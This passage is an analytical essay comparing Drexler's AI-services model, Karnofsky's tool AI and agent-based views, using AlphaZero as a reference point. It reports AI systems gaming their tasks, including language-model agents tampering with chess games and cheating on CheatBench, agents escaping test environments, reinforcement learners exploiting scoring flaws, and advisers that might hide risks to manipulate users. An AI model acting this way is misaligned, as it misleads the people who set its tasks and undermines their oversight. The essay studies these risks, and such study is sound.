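Drexler expected much more valuable work to follow the pattern of AlphaZero's players, with separate systems trained for separate tasks. In section 17 of his report, he considers a system that can both hold a witty conversation and drive a car. He finds it implausible that developers would get the best results by training one network for both tasks through reinforcement learning. He notes that researchers had found it hard to transfer skills even between similar video games.

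Drexler makes a broader claim in section 38: "Generality is a challenge, not a default". He finds it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. His model is a company in which chemists, accountants and engineers each learn their own trade. In section 39, he pictures all possible tasks as a space and AI services as tiles that cover it. The tiles vary in size, and when a new task falls into a gap, a development service makes a new tile.

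A large language model covers an enormous range of tasks. Developers first train one network to predict text on nearly every subject, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. By late 2026, a single model could write software, translate, answer medical questions and work on research mathematics, and the leading companies were building their products around such models, a development Drexler had not foreseen.

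Drexler's narrower prediction about reinforcement learning has held up better. These models got most of their breadth from predicting text, with reinforcement learning applied afterwards, rather than from rewarding an untrained network for driving and conversation. He also wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were the best at choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French. The success of general models does not refute this, because a model can be very good at many tasks without being the best at each. But broad, capable systems now exist, and the dispute over safety is about whether they would.

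The same question came up in the 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero. One participant doubted that AI would master chemistry long before mechanical engineering, because humans never evolved separate abilities for the two. Another replied that a general mind might consist of many specialised parts that it combines differently for each task. This participant compared it to a toolbox that has no special tool for building wardrobes, but from which a carpenter can build one using several tools that each do a small part of the work.

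Drexler had described something like this inside a neural network. The specialised parts of one translation system started out alike and divided up the work during training. This supports his view that complex work benefits from a division of labour. It gives much less support to his view of safety, which relies on people being able to test each part separately and control what passes between them. He warned that using one opaque system for a complex task would reproduce the task's structure inside the system and hide it. A general model may well have specialised parts, but its developers did not choose them and cannot easily remove one.

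### Drexler's answer to language models

Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, four years after publishing it. OpenAI's first GPT-2 paper had come out only a month after the report, and he admitted that language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected. He still thought his abstract model fitted the AI industry well. The table compares four of his earlier claims with his later judgement of them.

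| Claim in the 2019 report | Drexler's judgement in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Learning is separate from competent action | Stronger, because language models learn a great deal without acting or striving |
| General skills may require human-like practice in rich environments | Less of a concern, because models can get broad knowledge from text with little such practice |
| A single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services | Significantly weaker, though not refuted |
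| General agents offer little that services cannot | Still true, but agents now look easier to build, and people will probably build them |

His main defence was that general ability can support specialised work. Developers can adapt one language model to a particular job with extra training or a well-written prompt, and they often have good reason to, since a smaller, specialised version can be cheaper and more reliable. OpenAI later did this with GPT-5 Codex, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #134*, describes as a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming. On this account, services remain, and developers make them from the general model.

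Drexler also saw risks in language models. They can imitate many kinds of people, so they could play the part of a ruthless agent, whether or not such behaviour would be rational for them. Depending on the prompt, the same model might carry out a small task or draw up a plan for conquering the world. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, and so work much like well-behaved general agents. He hoped their more limited goals would make their failures milder, and he thought reckless or malicious people would be the greatest danger.

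Drexler's later writing goes further in the same direction. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls AI a resource rather than a thing and says that systems with many components have become dominant. Their developers increasingly work on what he calls orchestration, which means directing several models and tools towards one result. In a June 2025 article in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he goes as far as saying that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says teams of small models may rival large ones on narrow tasks, which could bring superintelligence closer while making it safer.

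Opinions differ on how well Drexler's forecast has done. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving, interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such services. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing would have led readers to expect, and that Yudkowsky's picture from 2017 looked more prophetic. In that picture, a research AI trained to obey orders seems to be obeying, but nobody can read its preferences because they are spread across neural networks. Another critic noted that large technology companies were openly trying to build general agents, so the popularity of services showed little about where the industry was heading.

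Clark and the commenter are describing different things. Drexler was right about how companies would package and sell AI, but wrong about the systems behind those products, and part of his case for safety depended on what those systems would be like. He had argued that a system optimised for one job would lose the knowledge and planning that the job did not need. But a translation service that runs on a general model keeps the model's knowledge of computer security, because the same network also has to serve programmers. The service's instructions are narrow, but general models have sometimes gone well beyond their instructions.

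The change also affects Drexler's argument that AI systems which propose and criticise plans would find it hard to collude, because that argument relied on differences between the systems. If a company builds all of them from one model, they share most of their training and probably many of their blind spots. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make copies differ through further training and different prompts, and can leave out shared memory. Those measures take little effort, but developers have to measure how much independence they create. AlphaZero cannot show how independent such copies would be, because its chess and Go players had separate networks and no means of communicating.

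## Tool AI: showing a plan instead of carrying it out

A general model keeps its broad knowledge whatever job a company gives it, so developers who want a bounded planner may find it easier to limit its actions than its knowledge. The simplest proposal of this kind is tool AI, in which the system works out a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. AlphaZero could run this way without playing any worse, by displaying its moves on a screen for somebody else to play.

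Critics doubt that showing a plan is as harmless as it sounds, or that people will be content with a system that only shows plans.

### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky argued for tools in part of his 2012 review, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead the program to trick anyone, because it isn't maximising anything that depends on what the user does next.

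He had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to found Skype and who put the chance of dying in an AI disaster above 10%. The exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a short program for a much more capable Google Maps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they match what the user wants.
2. Take each action on a list of possible actions and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
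3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if its score is the highest so far.
4. At the end of the list, report the best action, with predictions for different times and conditions.

In symbols, the program finds the action a, out of a set A, that makes this quantity largest:

U(f(a, D))

D is the data, f is the prediction function and U is the utility function. A tool and an agent find the winning action in the same way, but the tool displays it and the agent carries it out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could choose the tool version wherever calculating and executing are separate steps in the code, as they are in most modern software.

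One early objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is already acting on the world. Karnofsky answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed. It would report when more data would help, and people could relax their checks on data collection as the system proved reliable.

Tools are easy to confuse with oracles, which answer questions, and with Drexler's services. Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle", and Drexler also uses "oracle" for systems that give advice. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish tools from oracles because he thought a tool had no goal, whereas writers usually described an oracle as an agent locked in a box or given the goal of answering helpfully.

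| System | What it does with a plan | Why people might expect it to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Displays it | Nothing in the program favours getting the user to act |
| Oracle, in Karnofsky's sense | Gives it as an answer | People confine the system, or its goal is to be helpful |
| Service | Displays it or carries it out, depending on the task | The task, time and resources are limited |

Google Maps is both a tool and a service. A self-driving car can be a service but not a tool, and a program that spent ten years and a fortune on one plan could be a tool but not a service.

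### What the program leaves unexplained

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Yudkowsky disagreed in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He listed four components he called "magical", meaning nobody had said how they would work. The tool would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without checking every possible action, and explain the plan to the user.

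Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would plan routes by starting with a method such as A* search, which uses an estimate of the distance left to extend the most promising partial routes first. Faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. A general planner's answers would be much further from the best, so its plans would depend on what its search could easily find as well as on what the user wanted.

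He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning component might involve. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They studied the structure of the puzzle, invented new methods and ran them on computers. A tool that could outdo them would need to do original research and write its own programs. One reader of the reply thought such a system would be much more effective and potentially much riskier than a chess program that searches a fixed representation of the board.

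Yudkowsky uses chess to illustrate the trouble with explanations. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, might show that you must move a pawn or lose the game. The explanation would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, ending in positions scored by rough rules, and nobody could read it. AlphaZero's trees are much smaller, but a million simulations are still far too many to follow, and the scores come from a neural network.

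Chess players can accept this because they lose only a game if the move is bad. Yudkowsky then imagined a tool that reports a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. People could not work out whether the protein would fold as predicted, but they could at least make a little and test it. There is no safe way to test a plan to reform the banking system.

An obvious remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but the program then needs a way to score possible explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious scores go wrong. He adapted an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring reports by how good the outcome was might lead the program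 to tell the user a useful lie, and scoring them by how happy the user became might lead it to persuade the user to take drugs.

A participant in another 2012 discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, replied that the disease example still describes an agent. A tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so it would not select a report for its effect on the patient. This is correct for Karnofsky's program, which scores actions such as taking a medicine and only afterwards writes a report. The example works only if the program also scores sending the report as an action.

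Deep Blue shows why developers might be tempted to make it one. If the best plan is too complicated to follow, displaying it doesn't help the user, and an easy next step is to search for the explanation that works best on the user. The same participant admitted that the more precisely they defined a tool, the less confident they became that most powerful AIs would be tools.

### Does path-finding hide a danger?

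Several readers thought Yudkowsky kept describing agents after Karnofsky had proposed something else. One pointed out that A* search has no hidden motives. It finds a path between two points in a network, and if the map is wrong, a driver who follows the path gets lost. This reader wanted developers to start with such programs, test each one in dry runs until people trusted its model of the world, and leave corporate strategy until AI was good enough to be trusted with it.

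The reader also described how a harmless tool might become harder to judge. A program might tell schoolchildren which subjects to study and which careers to pursue. It does little harm with one user, but if every child uses it, its advice changes which careers pay well. If it recommends medicine to too many of them, it has to select which ones to steer elsewhere.

The readers were right about path-finding, for much the same reason that AlphaZero is safe. A route planner's model covers roads but not the people who might switch it off. But Karnofsky had a much more capable tool in mind. He told Tallinn that it need not be narrow and might be able to design superweapons and cure every disease. Tallinn suspected that it was either a narrow program, safe only because it fell below human level in some crucial way, or an oracle that seemed safe because they were imagining only narrow uses for it.

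Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but his reason was that it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about it serving a machine with a goal like making as many paperclips as possible. Making the tool work perfectly would not reduce this risk.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make the debate more precise by describing a tool version of AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input, using a vast collection of programs that might represent the world in any way, so nobody could read a plan for the real world out of it. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had often overcome this problem, and gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't think like a person but still produces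 a display that people understand.

Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple for the comparison. He pointed instead to the system that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it made a particular prediction would be much harder than finding out why Google Maps chose a route. Modern neural networks are closer to the Netflix winner than to a route planner, so the transparent display Karnofsky hoped for has become harder to build.

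### Scoring advice as if the client had accepted it

Drexler deals with manipulative advice in section 25 of his report, without claiming that the idea is new. He separates advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result if the client accepts it. Let V be the value of carrying out a plan, let doing nothing be worth zero, and let p be the probability that the client accepts the plan after reading the report. An adviser that is optimised for results maximises

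p × V

An adviser that is optimised for results if accepted maximises V alone. Some invented numbers show the difference.

| Report | p | V | Score for results | Score for results if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Plan A, with its risks hidden | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |

The adviser optimised for results hides the risks of Plan A, because that raises the score from 5 to 9. If it had to describe plans accurately, it would recommend Plan B, which is worse but which the client is more likely to accept. The other adviser recommends Plan A and gains nothing by hiding the risks, because its score doesn't depend on whether the client agrees.

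It also isn't penalized for hiding them, because the two reports on Plan A get the same score. Developers therefore still need a separate standard for accurate descriptions.

The programmers must also define the prediction correctly. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noted that the prediction function could predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. If the program predicts the effects of its own output, it will include the report's effect on its readers, which brings back the reason to manipulate them.

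Even a correct version can produce a bad plan. A reader of Yudkowsky's reply had suggested nearly the same design as Drexler. In it, the tool plans for an imaginary user who always follows its advice, then shows that plan to the real user. The reader observed that if the goal was to make the user happy, the tool would openly recommend taking drugs, since it would have no need to trick anyone. This is an improvement because the real user can refuse. But they would have to recognise that the plan is bad, and the most dangerous plans for the open world may look reasonable.

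Drexler accepts this limit. He thinks that avoiding plans that satisfy a request perversely depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He suggests that advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks. Developers then also wouldn't have to reduce everything a client cares about to one number.

He is less optimistic about the market. Developers competing for users may reward whatever advice people like best, and he expects such advice to be harmful in many cases, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

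Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, gives a real example in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. YouTube's recommendation system displays videos and lets the viewer choose, as a tool would. YouTube replaced a version that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for what viewers would do later. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". In Drexler's terms, YouTube moved to advice optimised for results because that worked better for the company.

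Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes to it on users to see what increases usage and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow its routes change the congestion it measures next. He calls it a "secret agent" whose goal is hard to see. This is a loose use of "agent", since people at Google make many of the decisions. But Google can select versions of a program for their effects on users even if the program has no goal of its own.

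### Whether people will settle for tools

Gwern argues that people will choose agents even where tools would be safer, because they want the result rather than the advice. Someone who uses Google Maps wants to get to the destination and would prefer not to have to drive there.

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nobody reasonable would be tempted to let Google Maps drive their car. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps. He added that most software already acts without a person's approval. For example, a computer moves data around its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix automatically. People think of software as giving suggestions because the suggestions are the part they see.

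Turning a tool into an agent may also take very little work. Tallinn pointed out that a short "master" program could repeatedly query a powerful predictor for the next action and carry it out. In his example, the program queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Language models later made it easy to start building such a system. One observer recalls that within a few weeks, in June 2020, somebody connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself.

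*Tools want to become agents*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the tool might recommend letting the AI act. The owner can say no, but only by accepting a plan that the tool rates as worse.

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits how much faster a process can get. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to make a plan and a person takes an hour to check it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better system makes the plan in six minutes, the whole process takes 66 minutes, and removing the person makes it 11 times as fast. So as the AI gets better, removing the person's check speeds up the process by a larger factor.

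The human role has shrunk in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, according to Gwern, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, but people still won games by choosing among the suggested moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

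So human approval of each move stopped being useful in chess, where AlphaZero excels. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. A government choosing between a quicker victory and fewer civilian deaths needs someone to decide which matters more, and better predictions alone cannot settle that.

Drexler relies on this difference in section 27, where he expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. He thinks human choice need not be slow even in an emergency, since a leader could quickly pick from a list of excellent options, or approve in advance a strategy that leaves room for extraordinary events. Giving up the final choice would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Amdahl's law gives little reason to remove human review here. If a government spends a week reviewing a strategy that takes a year to carry out, skipping the review saves about 2% of the total time.

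Gwern would reply that people can keep the right to decide but stop exercising it. Drivers who follow satellite navigation, for example, lose the habit of checking it. He reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that their workload was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. Drexler's argument explains why leaders would keep their authority, but it doesn't show that they would examine each plan closely enough for their authority to matter.

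By late 2026, companies were selling agents directly to consumers. The change began in October 2024, when Anthropic gave developers a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to subscribers on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. Operator used a web browser to fill in forms and order goods, but it asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, so people still made some of the decisions. OpenAI followed it in July 2025 with a broader product, ChatGPT agent.

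These products fit Gwern's prediction that people would want more than advice, and they count against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would remain the normal form of AI. They are weaker evidence against Drexler, who expected people to delegate routine decisions. Letting an agent order groceries gives it far less control than letting it run a company or an army. But anyone who proposes stopping at tools now has to persuade people to give up products they already use.

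### AlphaGo and the advantage of acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking, including at the work people would give to a tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should match a tool on some problems and beat it on the rest.

He counts many small choices as actions. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to look at again, how long to keep computing, and which examples to learn from next. If it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn more from another photograph of a cat than from another of a dog, so it learns faster if it can choose which it gets.

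Gwern uses AlphaGo as his example from games. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games, which Gwern describes as pure tool AI. Playing against itself then raised it from professional level to well above any human, partly by letting it explore positions that never appeared in those records. A program that only copies good players may also not know how to answer some very bad sequences, because good players avoid them.

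AlphaZero makes the case stronger, since it used no human games. In 2011, Karnofsky told Tallinn that a program could in theory learn to play superhuman chess by trial and error from the rules alone, though people had written the leading programs of the time largely by hand. He doubted that the method could produce general intelligence, because the program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. He expected programmers would first have to understand what general intelligence consists of.

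Developers then built language models with neither a perfect simulation nor such an understanding. These models are a problem for his definition of a tool, which relies on programmers separating the step that scores actions from the step that uses the scores. Nobody wrote those steps as separate code in a large neural network. Developers can still refuse to connect the network to email or a bank account, but they have less control over how it computes what it displays.

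AlphaGo practised entirely on a simulated board, however, which limits what Gwern can conclude from its training. Acting during training made the program a stronger planner, but the trained program can still serve as a tool. A Go player can use it to analyse a position and ignore its advice.

A reader who worked in high-frequency trading similarly objected that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but firms tightly restrict what they can do. Likewise, a system that picks its own training examples is very different from one that runs without supervision. Another critic agreed that agents would be useful, but argued that most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed dataset. On that view, developers could build a very capable predictor and add only as much freedom to act as a task requires.

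Language models fit this picture fairly well, since developers added tools and permissions after the models had learned to predict text. But this also makes restraint harder, because anyone with a good predictor already has most of what they need to build an agent.

### Narrow tools and artificial scientists

The idea of building only AI tools has returned as companies have turned to building agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025, Anthony Aguirre (2023) calls on people to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. He is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

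The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, as people do. Tool AI lacks at least one of these properties or has it only weakly. The site's chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable" and places it among the least worrying kinds of AI. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre also named AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold as early narrow tools.

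Aguirre's definition differs from Karnofsky's. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, so Karnofsky would call it an agent when it plays a match. For Aguirre it can still be a tool because it does nothing outside Go. Although Aguirre treats AlphaGo as a model of a safe system, he has also used it to make nearly the opposite point, that one part of the dangerous combination already exists. According to TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at nearly 100% on the current path, and cited self-driving cars and AlphaGo as evidence that developers already know how to make systems autonomous in narrow fields.

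Aguirre's tools need not be as narrow as a Go program. Keep The Future Human also allows general systems that only answer questions, and combinations of components that people can monitor. These combinations resemble Drexler's services. Aguirre argues that physicists and doctors with powerful tools could achieve most of what people want from AGI. He admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but argues that people can wait for safe AGI, whereas a mistake might be permanent.

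When a system does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. One way to provide this is mathematical proof. *Engineering the future* credits Omohundro, Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and others with exploring programs that provably have certain properties, such as a working off switch. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend this to much longer ones. A chess program's rules are exact enough for such proofs, but it is much harder to define precisely what it means for a plan not to harm people, let alone prove that it won't.

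Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks at the Université de Montréal, bases his proposal on science instead of games. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving the probability that each answer is true. People could use the Scientist AI to speed up research, help design more advanced AI, and check what AI agents propose to do.

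Bengio and colleagues' design addresses the disease example by letting the system make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. A forecast that the patient will die would then have to be correct even if the patient never heard it, so the system could not make it come true by announcing it. They use the same method to stop election forecasts from influencing the result.

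This protection can make forecasts less accurate. A traffic forecast that leaves out its own effect may send thousands of drivers down the same quiet street. To account for how many people will follow its advice, the system has to model the effect of giving it. Developers then need another way to stop the system from choosing forecasts for their effects.

Bengio and colleagues also reject Gwern's claim that serious research needs agents. They argue that a system can use its probabilities to design experiments without reinforcement learning. They also argue that more computing power would make the system both more accurate and safer, because its training has a single best solution, which more computation should approximate more closely. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that designing experiments is already a form of planning in the world. Both can be right, since a system can rank experiments by how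 much they would teach people and leave people to run them. It would still be ranking actions by their predicted results, so what it leaves out of the ranking matters.

Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may keep using agents, and they list ways to make agents less dangerous. These include narrow knowledge, a small range of actions and short planning horizons, all of which AlphaZero has. They also propose a guardrail in which a Scientist AI estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This check can run at machine speed, so Amdahl's law limits it much less than it limits human approval.

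The guardrail would have to be very accurate. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. An agent that takes a million actions, each just under the limit, would cause about 100 serious harms on average. An agent that searches for allowed actions may also tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

Opponents of these proposals mostly repeat Gwern's point about demand. *AGI isn't just a technology* accepts that a chess program has only limited agency, but finds it implausible that people will collectively stop before they build full agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that companies are building agents because their users want them, but adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents anyway.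 If so, a company that sets out to make a tool might end up with something more like an agent.

People do sometimes decline to build dangerous technologies. In the discussion of Karnofsky's objection, one commenter compared proposing tool AI to asking scientists to work on something less destructive than the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radiation. The second commenter thought the comparison was limited, however, because a nuclear programme needs huge facilities and political will, whereas an agent might need only powerful computers and the knowledge of how to build it.

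*LLMs as a planning overhang* describes a danger in keeping AI systems as tools for a long time. If companies spend years improving language models that plan well but do not act, the first person to build a capable agent can connect it to all that planning ability at once. The post suggests that it might therefore be safer to speed up research on agents and slow down the tools, so that agents arrive while their planning is still weak. Bengio's guardrail supports the opposite conclusion, because people could use the same strong predictors to check the agents, provided the checks were running before anyone connected an agent to the models.

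## Tests outside the closed game

AlphaZero stays on task, but we cannot tell which of its limits is responsible because it has them all at once. Other systems lack some of those limits. Researchers have let language models play chess on computers that the models could also tamper with, and DeepMind has applied AlphaZero's methods to mathematics. In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into real companies' systems. These cases differ in too many ways to count as controlled experiments, but they come closer than AlphaZero to testing what Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about.

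### Chess with more than chess moves

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues told language-model agents to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The agents could make ordinary moves and could also affect the computer running the game. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as doing something that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend.

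OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, according to the August 2025 revision of the paper, as cited by Ward (2026) in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs, so its true rate is probably between about 28% and 45%.

Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, also tampered without prompting. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack this training, tried such workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail.

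Even a small penalty can deter a planner that usually wins by honest play. But Stockfish is so strong that these agents had almost no chance of winning honestly, so they had much more to gain from any other route. Their goal covered only one game, yet they still acted outside it, as Yudkowsky would expect. Drexler could reply that the agents' instructions did not penalize tampering.

The experiment is still a poor comparison with AlphaZero, which learned only from games and chooses from a fixed list of moves. By contrast, o3 learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about computers, and then from reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem, and it could act on the computer itself. AlphaZero can also beat Stockfish, so it would have less to gain from tampering. A clean test would change one limit at a time in the same planner. That would require rebuilding AlphaZero,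 because its network cannot take in a description of its computer.

People also disagreed about whether the agents had cheated. One critic argued online that editing a game file is often normal, and that the agents had no indication that the researchers would object. Defenders of the paper accepted that the set-up was somewhat ambiguous but still thought "hacking" was accurate.

A 2026 replication suggests that the ambiguity matters a great deal. In September, Dean Valentine reported that the newest models still cheated in a variant of the test in which an agent could get help from a chess engine during the game. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated Valentine's test with one sentence changed. The original prompt said that the researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. The new prompt mentioned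 the agent's "chess ability with other players".

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 runs with the original sentence and in three with the new one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from six runs in 20 to none. The samples are small, but if the wording made no difference, all six of Fable's cheating runs would fall under the original sentence only about 1% of the time.

### Games that an agent can win honestly

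Phan and colleagues' own benchmark removes the unbeatable opponent. The agent starts from a favourable position in chess or Go and plays an opponent presented as another AI model, in a tournament meant to measure the agent's skill. It gets up to six fresh starts. It can also find and access an engine that recommends moves. The prompt does not explicitly forbid such help, but the researchers count any attempt to get it as cheating, even if the attempt fails. They ran similar tests in nine other areas, including writing, protein design and mathematics.

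| Agent | Cheating at chess and Go | Average over all ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go, but it cheated every time in the creative writing test, where it could read another candidate's work. A model's good behaviour in a board game, even one that gives it a chance to cheat, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in other work.

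The table is also evidence against the idea that any planner with broad knowledge will use every available way to win. All nine agents know a lot about computers, yet two of them left the engine alone in every game. When the prompt also asked agents to do their own work, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not cheat in any chess run, although Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 73% of its runs.

The software used to run the agents also changed the results. Muse Spark's rate in the games rose from 50% to 94% when the researchers replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose alternative, while Kimi K3's rate fell under the same change. The figures therefore describe a model together with the software around it. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the particular opportunities they planted.

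### Narrow learners that exploited their games

Systems with almost no knowledge of the world had been exploiting games long before this. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

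Two years later, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained programs to play old Atari games with a method modelled on evolution. In Q*bert, one program finished the first level and then hopped around in a way that triggered a bug. The game did not advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the program collected nearly a million points.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated figures played against each other in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls. The researchers had not realised that their simulated physics allowed this.

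Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that reinforcement learners commonly exploit flaws in how developers score them. The programs do not need to understand that they are doing so, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and a program cannot distinguish the rules its designers intended from the ones they wrote.

An older case appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories by Joel Lehman and colleagues. In a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row on an endless board. One program, which its author had evolved, made moves extremely far from the others. Opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed, and lost.

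The winning program had no model of memory or of its opponents' computers, but it affected them anyway because a crash counted as a win. The argument that training could never reward AlphaGo Zero for affecting the outside world assumes that the rules of Go alone decide who wins. If DeepMind's software had awarded the win to whichever side was still running after a crash, training could have favoured moves that caused crashes. AlphaZero's good behaviour therefore depends partly on engineers having correctly implemented the exact rules of three games.

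These cases give limited support to fears of a planner that works against people. The programs exploited flaws they happened to find during training, in plain view, and did nothing to stop anyone from fixing them. OpenAI could have changed how the boat race awarded points and retrained the program. A planner that understands its situation could find a flaw by reasoning, before encountering it in training, and could foresee that people would fix it.

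### Real problems through a fixed interface

Systems that work on real problems but can affect the world only through a narrow channel are better evidence for Drexler's reading. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It treats a statement still to be proved as the position, and a line of proof in Lean, a programming language that checks every step, as a move.

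AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each and trained on them before returning to the original.

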